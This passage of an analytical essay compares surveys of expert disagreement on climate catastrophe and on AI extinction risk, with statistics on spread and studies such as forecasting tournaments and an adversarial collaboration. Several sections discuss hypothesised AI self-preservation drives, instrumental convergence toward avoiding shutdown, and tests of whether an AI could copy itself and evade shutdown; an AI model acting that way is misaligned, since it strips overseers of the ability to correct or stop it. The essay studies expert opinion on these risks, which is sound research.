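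With so few respondents, the estimated risk of catastrophe depended largely on how their answers were combined. When Nordhaus used the survey to test his own economic model, he left out the three highest and three lowest estimates. This is a common way to stop extreme answers from dominating an average, but it removed every natural scientist, all of whom were among the pessimists. Roughgarden and Schneider kept all the responses and calculated a 4% chance that 6°C of warming by 2090 would halve world output. They warned that this figure was not a consensus, since several of the experts would have strongly disagreed with it.

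### Later estimates from larger groups

Howard and Sylvan put almost the same question to a much larger group in 2015. They invited 1,103 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals since 1994, and 365 completed the survey. For 3°C of warming by 2090, respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 22%, to a lasting loss of at least 25% of world income.

The median was twenty times as high as in Nordhaus's interviews. The change in disciplines is unlikely to explain the rise, because Howard and Sylvan surveyed only economists, who had given some of Nordhaus's lowest estimates. Howard and Sylvan introduced their question by saying that some people were concerned about such an outcome and that environmental tipping points might cause it, which may have made disaster easier to imagine. They also called it "low-probability", which could have had the opposite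 effect.

It is unclear whether the economists agreed more than Nordhaus's experts had. Their best estimates of the loss from 3°C of warming had a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points, roughly double the 5.7 points in the 1994 answers. But their average estimate was also nearly three times as high, at 10.2% compared with 3.6%, so the spread was somewhat smaller relative to the average.

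The economists agreed almost completely on the direction of the effect. About 97% thought that climate change would be harming the world economy by 2100 if governments introduced no major new policies, and 41% thought it already was. They resembled the climate scientists who agreed on the cause of warming but differed on how bad it would become.

*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) reports a survey of several hundred economists and climate scientists. Pindyck asked them how likely it was that, without significant new emissions cuts, climate change would reduce world output in 50 years by various large percentages. Many put the probability of a loss of at least 20% at 20% or more, but answers varied widely.

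Pindyck converted the answers into a social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm done by each tonne of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists' answers implied an average of about $300 or more, and economists' about $170. The disciplines still differed, but we can't say whether the gap had narrowed since 1994, because these figures also depend on how much each expert thought emissions would have to fall to avert an extreme loss.

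When Pindyck removed the outliers and kept only respondents who were highly confident in their answers, the figure fell to between $80 and $100. He made both changes together, so the drop doesn't show that confident experts were less worried. He concluded that opinions differed too much to support a single estimate, or even a narrow range.

### Tipping points

A large economic loss could come from a sudden change in the climate system or from slowly accumulated damage. Lenton, Held and colleagues define a tipping point in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* as a threshold at which a tiny disturbance can change the state of a system. They used an expert elicitation to help rank parts of the climate system by their sensitivity to warming and the uncertainty of the physics.

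In 2009, *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, by Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, reported probabilities from 43 scientists for five tipping points: a major reorganisation of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a lasting shift in El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

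Each scientist gave a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, so their individual uncertainty could be distinguished from disagreement among them. Kriegler and colleagues found large uncertainty, but the scientists still gave some of the events substantial probabilities. The team used their answers to calculate conservative minimum probabilities that at least one of the five events would be triggered: 16% if the planet warmed by 2°C to 4°C above its temperature in 2000, and 56% if it warmed by more than 4°C. This conservative method still produced a high figure from divided opinions, partly because only one of the five events had to be triggered.

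The scientists also disagreed about individual events. *The odds of tipping*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where several of the team worked, notes that they differed on how likely the West Antarctic ice sheet was to disintegrate. It suggests that the higher estimates may reflect the recent discovery that glaciers on the Antarctic Peninsula sped up after the floating ice shelves in front of them broke up. If so, some experts had changed their estimates in response to new measurements, as many climate scientists had on attribution. But the measurements came from a smaller neighbouring system, so experts could still disagree about the main ice sheet.

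### Agreement on the cause without agreement on the tail

The likelihood of the worst outcomes depends heavily on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, Morgan and Keith (1995) asked 16 US climate scientists about it, among other things. Official scientific assessments provide a longer record of expert judgement on climate sensitivity.

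In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) point out in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* that the IPCC gave the same range in 2013, despite considerable efforts to narrow it. The IPCC called this range "likely", meaning a probability of more than 66%, which left up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lay outside it.

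By 2013, scientists had settled the main question about the cause of recent warming, but they had not reduced the stated uncertainty about how strongly the planet would respond. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. It raised the bottom by one degree and lowered the top by half a degree, so most of the narrowing came from ruling out mild outcomes.

Evidence that experts converged is much weaker for catastrophe than for attribution. Opinion moved towards greater concern on both questions that researchers asked more than once, about sudden devastation and about losing a quarter of world income, but did not clearly converge on either. Each comparison has only two dates and uses different samples, so experts may have converged in ways these surveys could not detect. But none of the probability estimates for extreme losses shows agreement comparable to the large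 majorities that formed on human causes between 1996 and 2016.

None of these researchers asked about human extinction. Most of the outcomes they described would leave billions of people alive. One was the loss of a quarter of world income, which Howard and Sylvan compared to the fall in output during the Great Depression. The answer closest to an extinction estimate came from one of Nordhaus's respondents, apparently a natural scientist, who gave a 1-in-10 chance that 6°C of warming by 2090 would destroy all the world's economic output. Nobody could survive for long if the world produced nothing, although the respondent may not have meant the figure literally.

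## The two sets of answers measured on the same scale

Nobody has asked both fields the same question, so the table compares similar questions. The first three rows concern the size or speed of a change, and the next three concern the chance of a catastrophe. The last two also concern catastrophe, but their answers are in words. Stewart and colleagues collected the three early climate results, and the AI results come from Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts.

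| Question | Respondents | Response rate | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 1990: chance of "greenhouse warming of at least 2°C" within 100 years | 331 researchers (newsletter survey) | 22% | 9% said under 10% | 19% said over 90% |
| Climate, 1991: chance of human-induced warming of 2°C or more within 50 to 100 years | 400 members of two scientific societies (Gallup) | Not reported | 26% said under 30% | 22% said 70% or more |
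| AI, 2023: chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct | 299 AI authors | 15% | 23% said 20% or less | 9% said over 80% |
| Climate, 2015: chance that 3°C of warming by 2090 costs at least 25% of world income | 365 economists (Howard and Sylvan) | 33% | Half said 10% or less | Mean of 22%, so some said far more |
| AI, 2023: chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 AI authors | 15% | 53% said under 10% | 47% said 10% or more |
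| AI, 2023: chance that the long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 AI authors | 15% | 42% said under 5% | 10% said 25% or more |
| Climate, 1991–92: will current policies come to risk "a runaway greenhouse effect"? | 113 scientists (Greenpeace) | 28% | 47% said "probably not" | 13% said "probably" |
| AI, 2022: is an AI catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" plausible this century? | 327 language researchers | 5% | 64% disagreed | 36% agreed |

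The intelligence explosion is the idea that once AI systems do nearly all research, they will speed up their own improvement, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. It compares well with the 2°C questions because it also concerns how far a process will go, and a respondent can think it likely without expecting a disaster.

### An index of spread

The standard deviation is hard to compare across these questions because the largest possible value depends on the average answer. If the average is 50%, answers can lie up to 50 points away on both sides. If the average is 5%, most people must have answered close to zero. One way to allow for this is to divide the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by the largest variance that the average permits:

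D = variance / (m(1 − m))

D is the variance of a group's answers divided by m(1 − m), where m is the mean answer written as a fraction. D is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if everyone says either 0% or 100%. If half of a group says 1% and half says 99%, the variance is 0.49², or 0.24, and m(1 − m) is 0.25, so D is 0.96.

D also separates disagreement between respondents from each respondent's own doubt. If someone picks a respondent at random and uses that person's probability as the forecast, the total uncertainty about whether the event will happen is m(1 − m). Part of this is the variance of the answers, which comes from not knowing who will be picked. The rest is the average of p(1 − p), where p is each respondent's own answer, and p(1 − p) is largest for people who say 50%. D is therefore the share of the total uncertainty that comes from disagreement.

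For climate, the best data come from the three groups into which Stewart and colleagues sorted 89 scientists by their answers about the rate of warming. The 13 sceptics gave the IPCC's range a mean probability of 21.9%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. The 39 who stressed uncertainty gave 54.9%, with a deviation of 11.9, and the 37 close to the IPCC gave 85.1%, with a deviation of 12.0. The calculation has four steps:

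1. The mean, weighted by group size, is (13 × 21.9 + 39 × 54.9 + 37 × 85.1) / 89, or 62.6%.
2. The weighted average of the squared deviations within the groups is 166.
3. The weighted average of the squared distances between each group's mean and 62.6 is 478.
4. The total variance is 644, so the standard deviation is 25.4 points, and D is 0.0644 / (0.626 × 0.374), or 0.28.

About 28% of the uncertainty in this sample was disagreement, and the other 72% was the scientists' own doubt. The calculation leaves out 26 people who answered the question but were not in any of the three groups. Their average answer was about 47%, and including them would hardly change D if their answers were about as spread out as the rest.

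For the other surveys that reported the share of respondents in each band, treating everyone in a band as if they had answered at its midpoint gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The next table combines these estimates with the known standard deviations for the two AI questions.

| Question | Mean | Standard deviation | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 1991–92: IPCC's range is right | 63% | 25 points | 0.28 |
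| Climate, 1990: at least 2°C (estimate) | 61% | 28 points | 0.33 |
| Climate, 1991: at least 2°C, without "don't know" (estimate) | 48% | 26 points | 0.28 |
| AI, 2023: intelligence explosion (estimate) | 44% | 25 points | 0.26 |
| AI, 2023: extinction or disempowerment, general version | 16% | 23 points | 0.39 |
| AI, 2023: the same, from loss of control | 19% | 26 points | 0.43 |

In percentage points, AI researchers disagreed about extinction roughly as much as climate scientists had disagreed about warming. Measured by D, they were somewhat more divided, because their average answers were much lower, which left less room for spread.

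The question about extremely bad outcomes, which every AI respondent received, casts doubt on that ranking. The standard deviation of the answers was not published, but the shares and the mean of 9% limit its range. D is lowest, at about 0.04, if the answers in each band are as close to the mean as possible. It is highest, at about 0.43, if 3.6% of respondents said 100% and the others gave the lowest answer in their band. Neither extreme is likely. If answers in the four bands centred on 2%, 5%, 12% and 38%, which fits the mean, D would be about 0.13, or somewhat higher if answers also varied within the bands. So whether the AI researchers were more or less divided than the climate scientists may depend on whether they gave a single probability or divided 100% among five outcomes.

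### Ratings on seven and five points

Bray and von Storch used seven-point scales, on which evenly spread answers have a standard deviation of 2.0 and answers split equally between 1 and 7 have a standard deviation of 3.0. In the 1996 and 2003 surveys, they reported standard deviations of about 1.2 to 1.8 for questions about models, causes, impacts and policy. Scientists agreed most that climate change would harm some societies (1.22 in 1996) and least about human causes (1.84 in 2003). The standard deviation for human causes was therefore close to that of an even spread and far below that of an equal split between the two extremes.

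D can also be calculated for these ratings, by treating 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, and the results show that D can stay the same despite a large shift in opinion. Between 1996 and 2015/16, the share of climate scientists who accepted that climate change was mostly human-caused rose from 40% to 87%, although part of the rise came from a change of wording. The standard deviation fell from 1.80 to 1.36, but D was 0.36 in both years. As the average moved towards one end of the scale, the greatest possible spread shrank about as fast as the actual spread, and the few remaining dissenters were further from everyone else.

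D measures how close a group is to splitting into two extreme camps, given its average, not whether there is a consensus. The values of about 0.4 for extinction therefore do not mean that AI researchers are further from consensus than climate scientists were in 1991.

Researchers in both fields have also answered questions on five-point scales. On such a scale, the standard deviation is 1.41 if answers are spread evenly and 2.0 if half the respondents choose each extreme. Stewart and colleagues' respondents rated four statements about climate science and policy, and the standard deviations of their answers were between 1.22 and 1.30. AI researchers' answers varied less when they rated how much society should prioritise safety research (0.99) and how important a problem Stuart Russell's argument raised (about 1.0). Their answers on the intelligence explosion had a standard deviation of 1.27,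 which is typical of the climate statements. Small differences between these figures mean little because the scales had different labels, and people may choose "strongly disagree" more readily than "not a real problem".

### Where the answers lie

AI researchers' answers to the general version of the extinction question had nearly as large a standard deviation as climate scientists' answers about warming, but they were distributed differently. The climate scientists' answers were spread across the whole range, with many in the middle. Among Gallup's respondents who gave a number, 31% said less than 30% and 26% said 70% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered at least 40 points. The middle half of the AI researchers' answers covered only 19 points. Most AI researchers gave low answers that were fairly close together in percentage points, and a minority with much higher answers accounted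 for most of the variance.

The 2022 survey, a year earlier, had the same lopsided distribution. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, lined up every respondent's answer to show what the median of 5% left out. The mean was 14%, which is possible only if a sizeable group answered far above the median.

The matched questions suggest that the apparent difference in how the two professions disagree comes mostly from what they were asked. When AI researchers judged the intelligence explosion argument, 23% put its chance of being right at 20% or less, 24% at 21–40%, 24% at 41–60%, 20% at 61–80% and 9% above 80%. These answers were spread much like the climate scientists' answers about 2°C, and their estimated standard deviation of 25 percentage points is the same as in Stewart and colleagues' survey.

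Climate experts also gave skewed answers when asked about catastrophe. In Nordhaus's interviews, the mean estimate of the chance that 3°C of warming would cost a quarter of world income was nearly ten times the median. In the larger 2015 survey, the economists' mean was 2.2 times their median, compared with 3.2 times for AI researchers on the general extinction question and 1.9 times on the loss-of-control version. Answers about unlikely disasters seem to cluster near zero regardless of who gives them.

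The usual comparison, between AI researchers' opinions on extinction in 2023 and climate scientists' opinions on 2°C of warming in 1991, is therefore a poor one. It is better to compare opinions about catastrophe in both fields, though the climate data on catastrophe are sparser and mostly later.

### Percentage points or odds

Which field was more divided also depends on how one measures the distance between two probabilities. The gap between 1% and 10% is nine percentage points, the same as the gap between 50% and 59%. But as a ratio of odds, the first gap is much larger. Moving from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9, while moving from 50% to 59% multiplies them by only about 1.44.

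Statisticians often use log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so that equal ratios of odds become equal distances. On that scale, 1% and 10% are 2.40 apart, while 50% and 59% are 0.36 apart, so two respondents who answer 1% and 10% disagree more than six times as much as two who answer 50% and 59%.

AI researchers were less divided than climate scientists in percentage points but more divided in odds. On the general extinction question, the middle half of AI researchers' answers probably ran from about 1% to 20%, and the odds at the top of that range are 25 times the odds at the bottom. For the climate scientists Gallup surveyed, a generous estimate from the published shares is 20% to 75%, a 12-fold difference in odds.

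Percentage points are better for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss rises by the same amount from 1% to 10% as from 50% to 59%. Log odds are better for measuring how differently two people read the evidence. Moving from 1% to 10% is justified only by evidence 11 times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not, while moving from 50% to 59% requires evidence only 1.44 times as probable.

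Log odds have a serious drawback here, because some people in both fields answered 0%, which has log odds of minus infinity. An analyst has to replace those answers with another number. Using 0.1% gives log odds of −6.9, while using one in a million gives −13.8, twice as far from even odds. Grace thinks many answers of 0% and 1% in the AI survey may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this hardly affects the median or the mean. However, it could dominate any measure of spread in log odds, so no single figure for spread on that scale deserves much trust. The comparison of middle halves is less affected, because it ignores the lowest quarter of the answers, but it still depends on whether people who wrote 1% meant it.

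### Differences that no arithmetic repairs

Measuring the answers on the same scale does not make 2°C of warming equivalent to human extinction. Respondents asked about 2°C were judging an amount of warming that the IPCC had forecast in 1990, whereas AI researchers had no comparable assessment to accept or reject. In the climate question with the best data, respondents were asked whether the IPCC's range was right. Two scientists could both answer 20% and be counted as agreeing under D, even if one expected hardly any warming and the other expected far more than the IPCC did.

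The climate questions covered 50 to 100 years, while the general version of the extinction question had no time limit. A researcher who expects dangerous AI in 20 years and one who expects it in 300 could give the same answer to the general version, a problem the hundred-year version avoids.

Because of non-response, the spread in the whole population could be quite different from the spread among respondents. About 85% of the AI researchers who received the 2023 survey did not take part. If they would all have answered 5% to the general extinction question, D for the whole population would be 0.15 instead of 0.39. If they would all have answered 0%, D would be 0.48, even though most of the field would have given the same answer. The climate surveys have the same problem, and it is harder to assess for Gallup's because no response rate is available.

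Finally, the spread depends on who counts as an expert, which each survey defined differently. Adding a group with a different outlook can widen the spread without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The two medians are less than three percentage points apart, but the odds differ by a factor of about eight.

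## Why experts disagree with one another

Surveys can measure how much experts disagree, but they rarely show why. Stewart and colleagues ended their 1992 paper by asking for research into why experts disagree instead of more counts of how many do. Researchers have since done some of that work on AI risk by testing how well AI experts know the arguments, having opponents debate for months, and polling an audience before and after a talk.

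### Familiarity and concern

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of the people he wrote to had published at NeurIPS. He added about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship during which he ran the survey.

Respondents said how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from mainstream machine learning. Field also drew nine statements from 42 interviews with AI experts, and respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

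Field found two sets of opinions that tended to go together. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. His evidence is correlations between answers, which would also appear if respondents were spread evenly between the two outlooks, so the survey does not establish that experts have split into two camps.

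About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's abstract gives 78%). But 43% also agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against could agree with both. Agreement that researchers should be concerned is therefore weak evidence of how large respondents think the danger is.

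Field thinks that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. One of his examples is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. A system that runs a factory and one that proves theorems would both fail at their tasks if someone switched them off. According to the results section, 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract instead describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

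Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), for example, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But no more than about 25 people were familiar with the concept, so the 15% represents three or four respondents. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

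Even this weak link may come mainly from the safety researchers, whose average answers were very different from everyone else's.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
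| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they apparently come from seven people. If those seven knew instrumental convergence well, as one would expect, the gap between them and everyone else would alone produce a correlation of about −0.2. Familiarity and concern might then be almost unrelated among the other respondents. Field does not report the correlation without the safety researchers, which would show whether this is the case.

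*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field's survey as showing that experts disagree partly because their exposure to the main safety arguments differs. The survey does not show that, because worry may come first and lead people to learn the safety terms. Worry may also explain why the more worried AI Impacts respondents had thought more about the subject. Colleagues could also pass on both the worry and the terms.

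The table gives another reason to doubt that most researchers are calm because they are unfamiliar with the argument for instrumental convergence. If that were so, safety researchers and the others should have differed a great deal on the idea behind it, that self-preservation drives will emerge. Just over half of all respondents accepted this idea, so some must have done so without knowing the term. The groups differed least on this question, and much more on whether people could turn a dangerous system off and how far away AGI is.

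### Opinion before and after hearing the arguments

Field also ran an experiment that was better suited to testing for a cause. After respondents rated the nine statements, the survey software randomly assigned each of them one of four short passages to read, and they rated the statements again. Three passages warned about AI or other technologies. The fourth, a WIRED article on preventing the misuse of AI, did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as a baseline.

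Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that people hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them. This is hard to reconcile with his view that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. If it did, reading unfamiliar arguments should have changed some minds. But the experiment was a weak test of either idea, because only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per passage, and they read for less than five minutes.

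A longer event had a clearer effect. In March 2026 about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Respondents answered an adapted version of the general AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment by choosing one of seven probability ranges, assuming, as instructed, that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

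The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from about 51% to 57%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. Those who knew less about the subject were more likely to choose a higher range. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down |
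|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

These results are weak evidence of what AI researchers think. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and its median estimate was already about ten times that of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. People answered straight after the event and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The study had no comparison group. It shows that a persuasive event can raise newcomers' estimates, but a talk by a sceptic might have lowered them by as much.

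Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments did not give significantly higher estimates than those who had heard little. This finding is more relevant to the link between familiarity and concern, but it does not refute Field, because the audience chose to attend, and that could have hidden a link that exists elsewhere. People who know little about AI risk and are not worried about it will rarely spend an evening on the subject, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than most newcomers. After the talk, people with less prior exposure gave higher estimates than those with more.

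### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave people far more time to change their minds, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. From June to October, 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest specialised in one or more of these risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the debate worked. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in groups of superforecasters or groups of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated and forecast again.

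The organisers wanted to reward both accuracy and persuasion, but they had no way to check forecasts about 2100. For long-range questions, they therefore used reciprocal scoring, which gave participants credit for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. They also offered prizes for good written explanations to encourage participants to share their best arguments.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction by 2100, defined to include a fall in the population to below 5,000, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Only 29 AI experts contributed to that median. The AI experts also gave a median 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, compared with the superforecasters' 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability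 forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the incentives.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so the two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen once AGI existed.

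Some of the disagreement was not specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks. Knowledge of machine learning can hardly explain views on nuclear war. People may differ in how fragile they think civilisation is, or in how readily they assign a noticeable probability to something that has never happened.

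Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about a future so distant that they won't be embarrassed if they are wrong. In support, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

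The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how much others agree is stronger evidence of bias, but the climate scientists in 1991 also tended to assume their colleagues shared their opinions.

The experts who took part were not typical of their fields. Commenters on the institute's announcement point out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggests that those who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, although nobody tested the participants' personalities. The gap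 may therefore partly reflect which experts were willing to spend months discussing human extinction.

Several participants also gave more mundane reasons for the lack of persuasion. They recalled that replies could take more than a week, many of the written notes seemed hasty, and their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. One had wanted to arrange calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

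### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute's next project, in April and May 2023, addressed many of these complaints through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The project brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, most of them AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

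The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's views and looked for questions that might divide them. The sceptics also read recommended material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists.

At the start of the debate, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

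Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case is unlikely to explain the gap. Other adversarial collaborators also seldom abandon their positions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many of those scholars had run studies together and so had new data to argue about, whereas the AI participants mostly had only each other's reasoning.

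The project found that both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

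The two groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the median concerned participant saying 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, and included severe falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the groups' medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. It is unclear whether the longer period or the wider range of harms mattered more. Still, if a question covers only the years to 2100, some disagreement about when AI will become dangerous will look like disagreement about whether it will.

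The groups also reasoned from different starting points. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants began with what happened to other species after humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before they accepted the theory.

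Participants suggested many "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would make the concerned group less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

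An example they give helps explain why the figure is so low. A sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a "yes" on some crux. Her estimate would rise to 3.37% after a yes and fall to 0.41% after a no. That is a large change relative to her starting estimate, but even a yes would leave her far below the concerned group's 20%.

No single question was likely to resolve much more of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. The answers to several questions together could resolve more, but the project did not estimate how much because it did not ask how the questions were related.

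The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot show why AI researchers in general give different answers. The superforecasters' record also cannot settle which group to believe. It consists mostly of forecasts over less than two years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the tournament's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the short-range questions.

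### Explanations from the climate debate

In 1992 Stewart and colleagues considered several explanations for disagreement among climate scientists, and doubted that flawed survey methods fully explained it. There is further reason to doubt this for AI, because participants in the adversarial collaboration worked with detailed definitions for weeks and still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred.

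Another explanation was that scientists form opinions to suit their politics or interests and then choose evidence to match. Stewart and colleagues thought this appealing, but their results did not support it. Scientists agreed more about policy than about the science, whereas politics should have divided them most on policy. The team's own survey showed the same pattern. On a five-point scale, the scientists most sceptical of the IPCC and those closest to it differed by 1.2 points on whether uncertainty justified delay, and by 1.8 to 2.1 points on three statements about what scientists believed.

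This is good evidence that politics isn't the whole explanation, but not that politics had no influence, as the team acknowledged. The policy questions were general enough for people with different politics to agree on them. Politics can also affect what people believe about the facts. Someone who dislikes regulation may find it easier to doubt a forecast of warming than to accept it and argue for doing nothing.

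Values and beliefs about the facts are also hard to separate in AI. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 1.8 among those who wanted it never to be built. Those who wanted AGI soon may have believed what suited their hopes, or reasoned sensibly that a machine with a reliable off switch is safer to build. There is little evidence that simple self-interest explains the disagreement, although the numbers are small. The 14 respondents from industry rejected the idea that safety work wastes time slightly more firmly than academics did.

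Stewart and colleagues also suggested that training and experience lead scientists to approach a problem differently, for example by using different analogies or weighing the same information differently. Their survey could not test this, but the adversarial collaboration is a clear example. The sceptics compared AI with earlier periods of gradual change, while the concerned group compared it with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Both comparisons have some basis in history, and no measurement can show which one fits AI better until AI is much more capable.

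Scientists also listen to different people, as the three groups of climate scientists did in 1991. In the AI project, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that if trusted people changed their minds, it would be a sign of important new evidence, though some participants may not want to stand apart from their peers. Either way, 11 people who rely on one another's judgment provide fewer than 11 independent opinions.

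Finally, when experts go beyond the available data, they rely on the same judgment as everyone else. They can take in only so much information, may give weight to irrelevant details, and do not always apply their own standards consistently. Stewart and colleagues thought people often overlooked this explanation. It fits the AI surveys, in which the average estimate was higher when the question named loss of control than when it asked about AI advances in general. Inconsistent judgment can explain some of the scatter in the answers, but random inconsistency would not keep the same people on opposite sides for eight weeks.

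### Which kind of expertise

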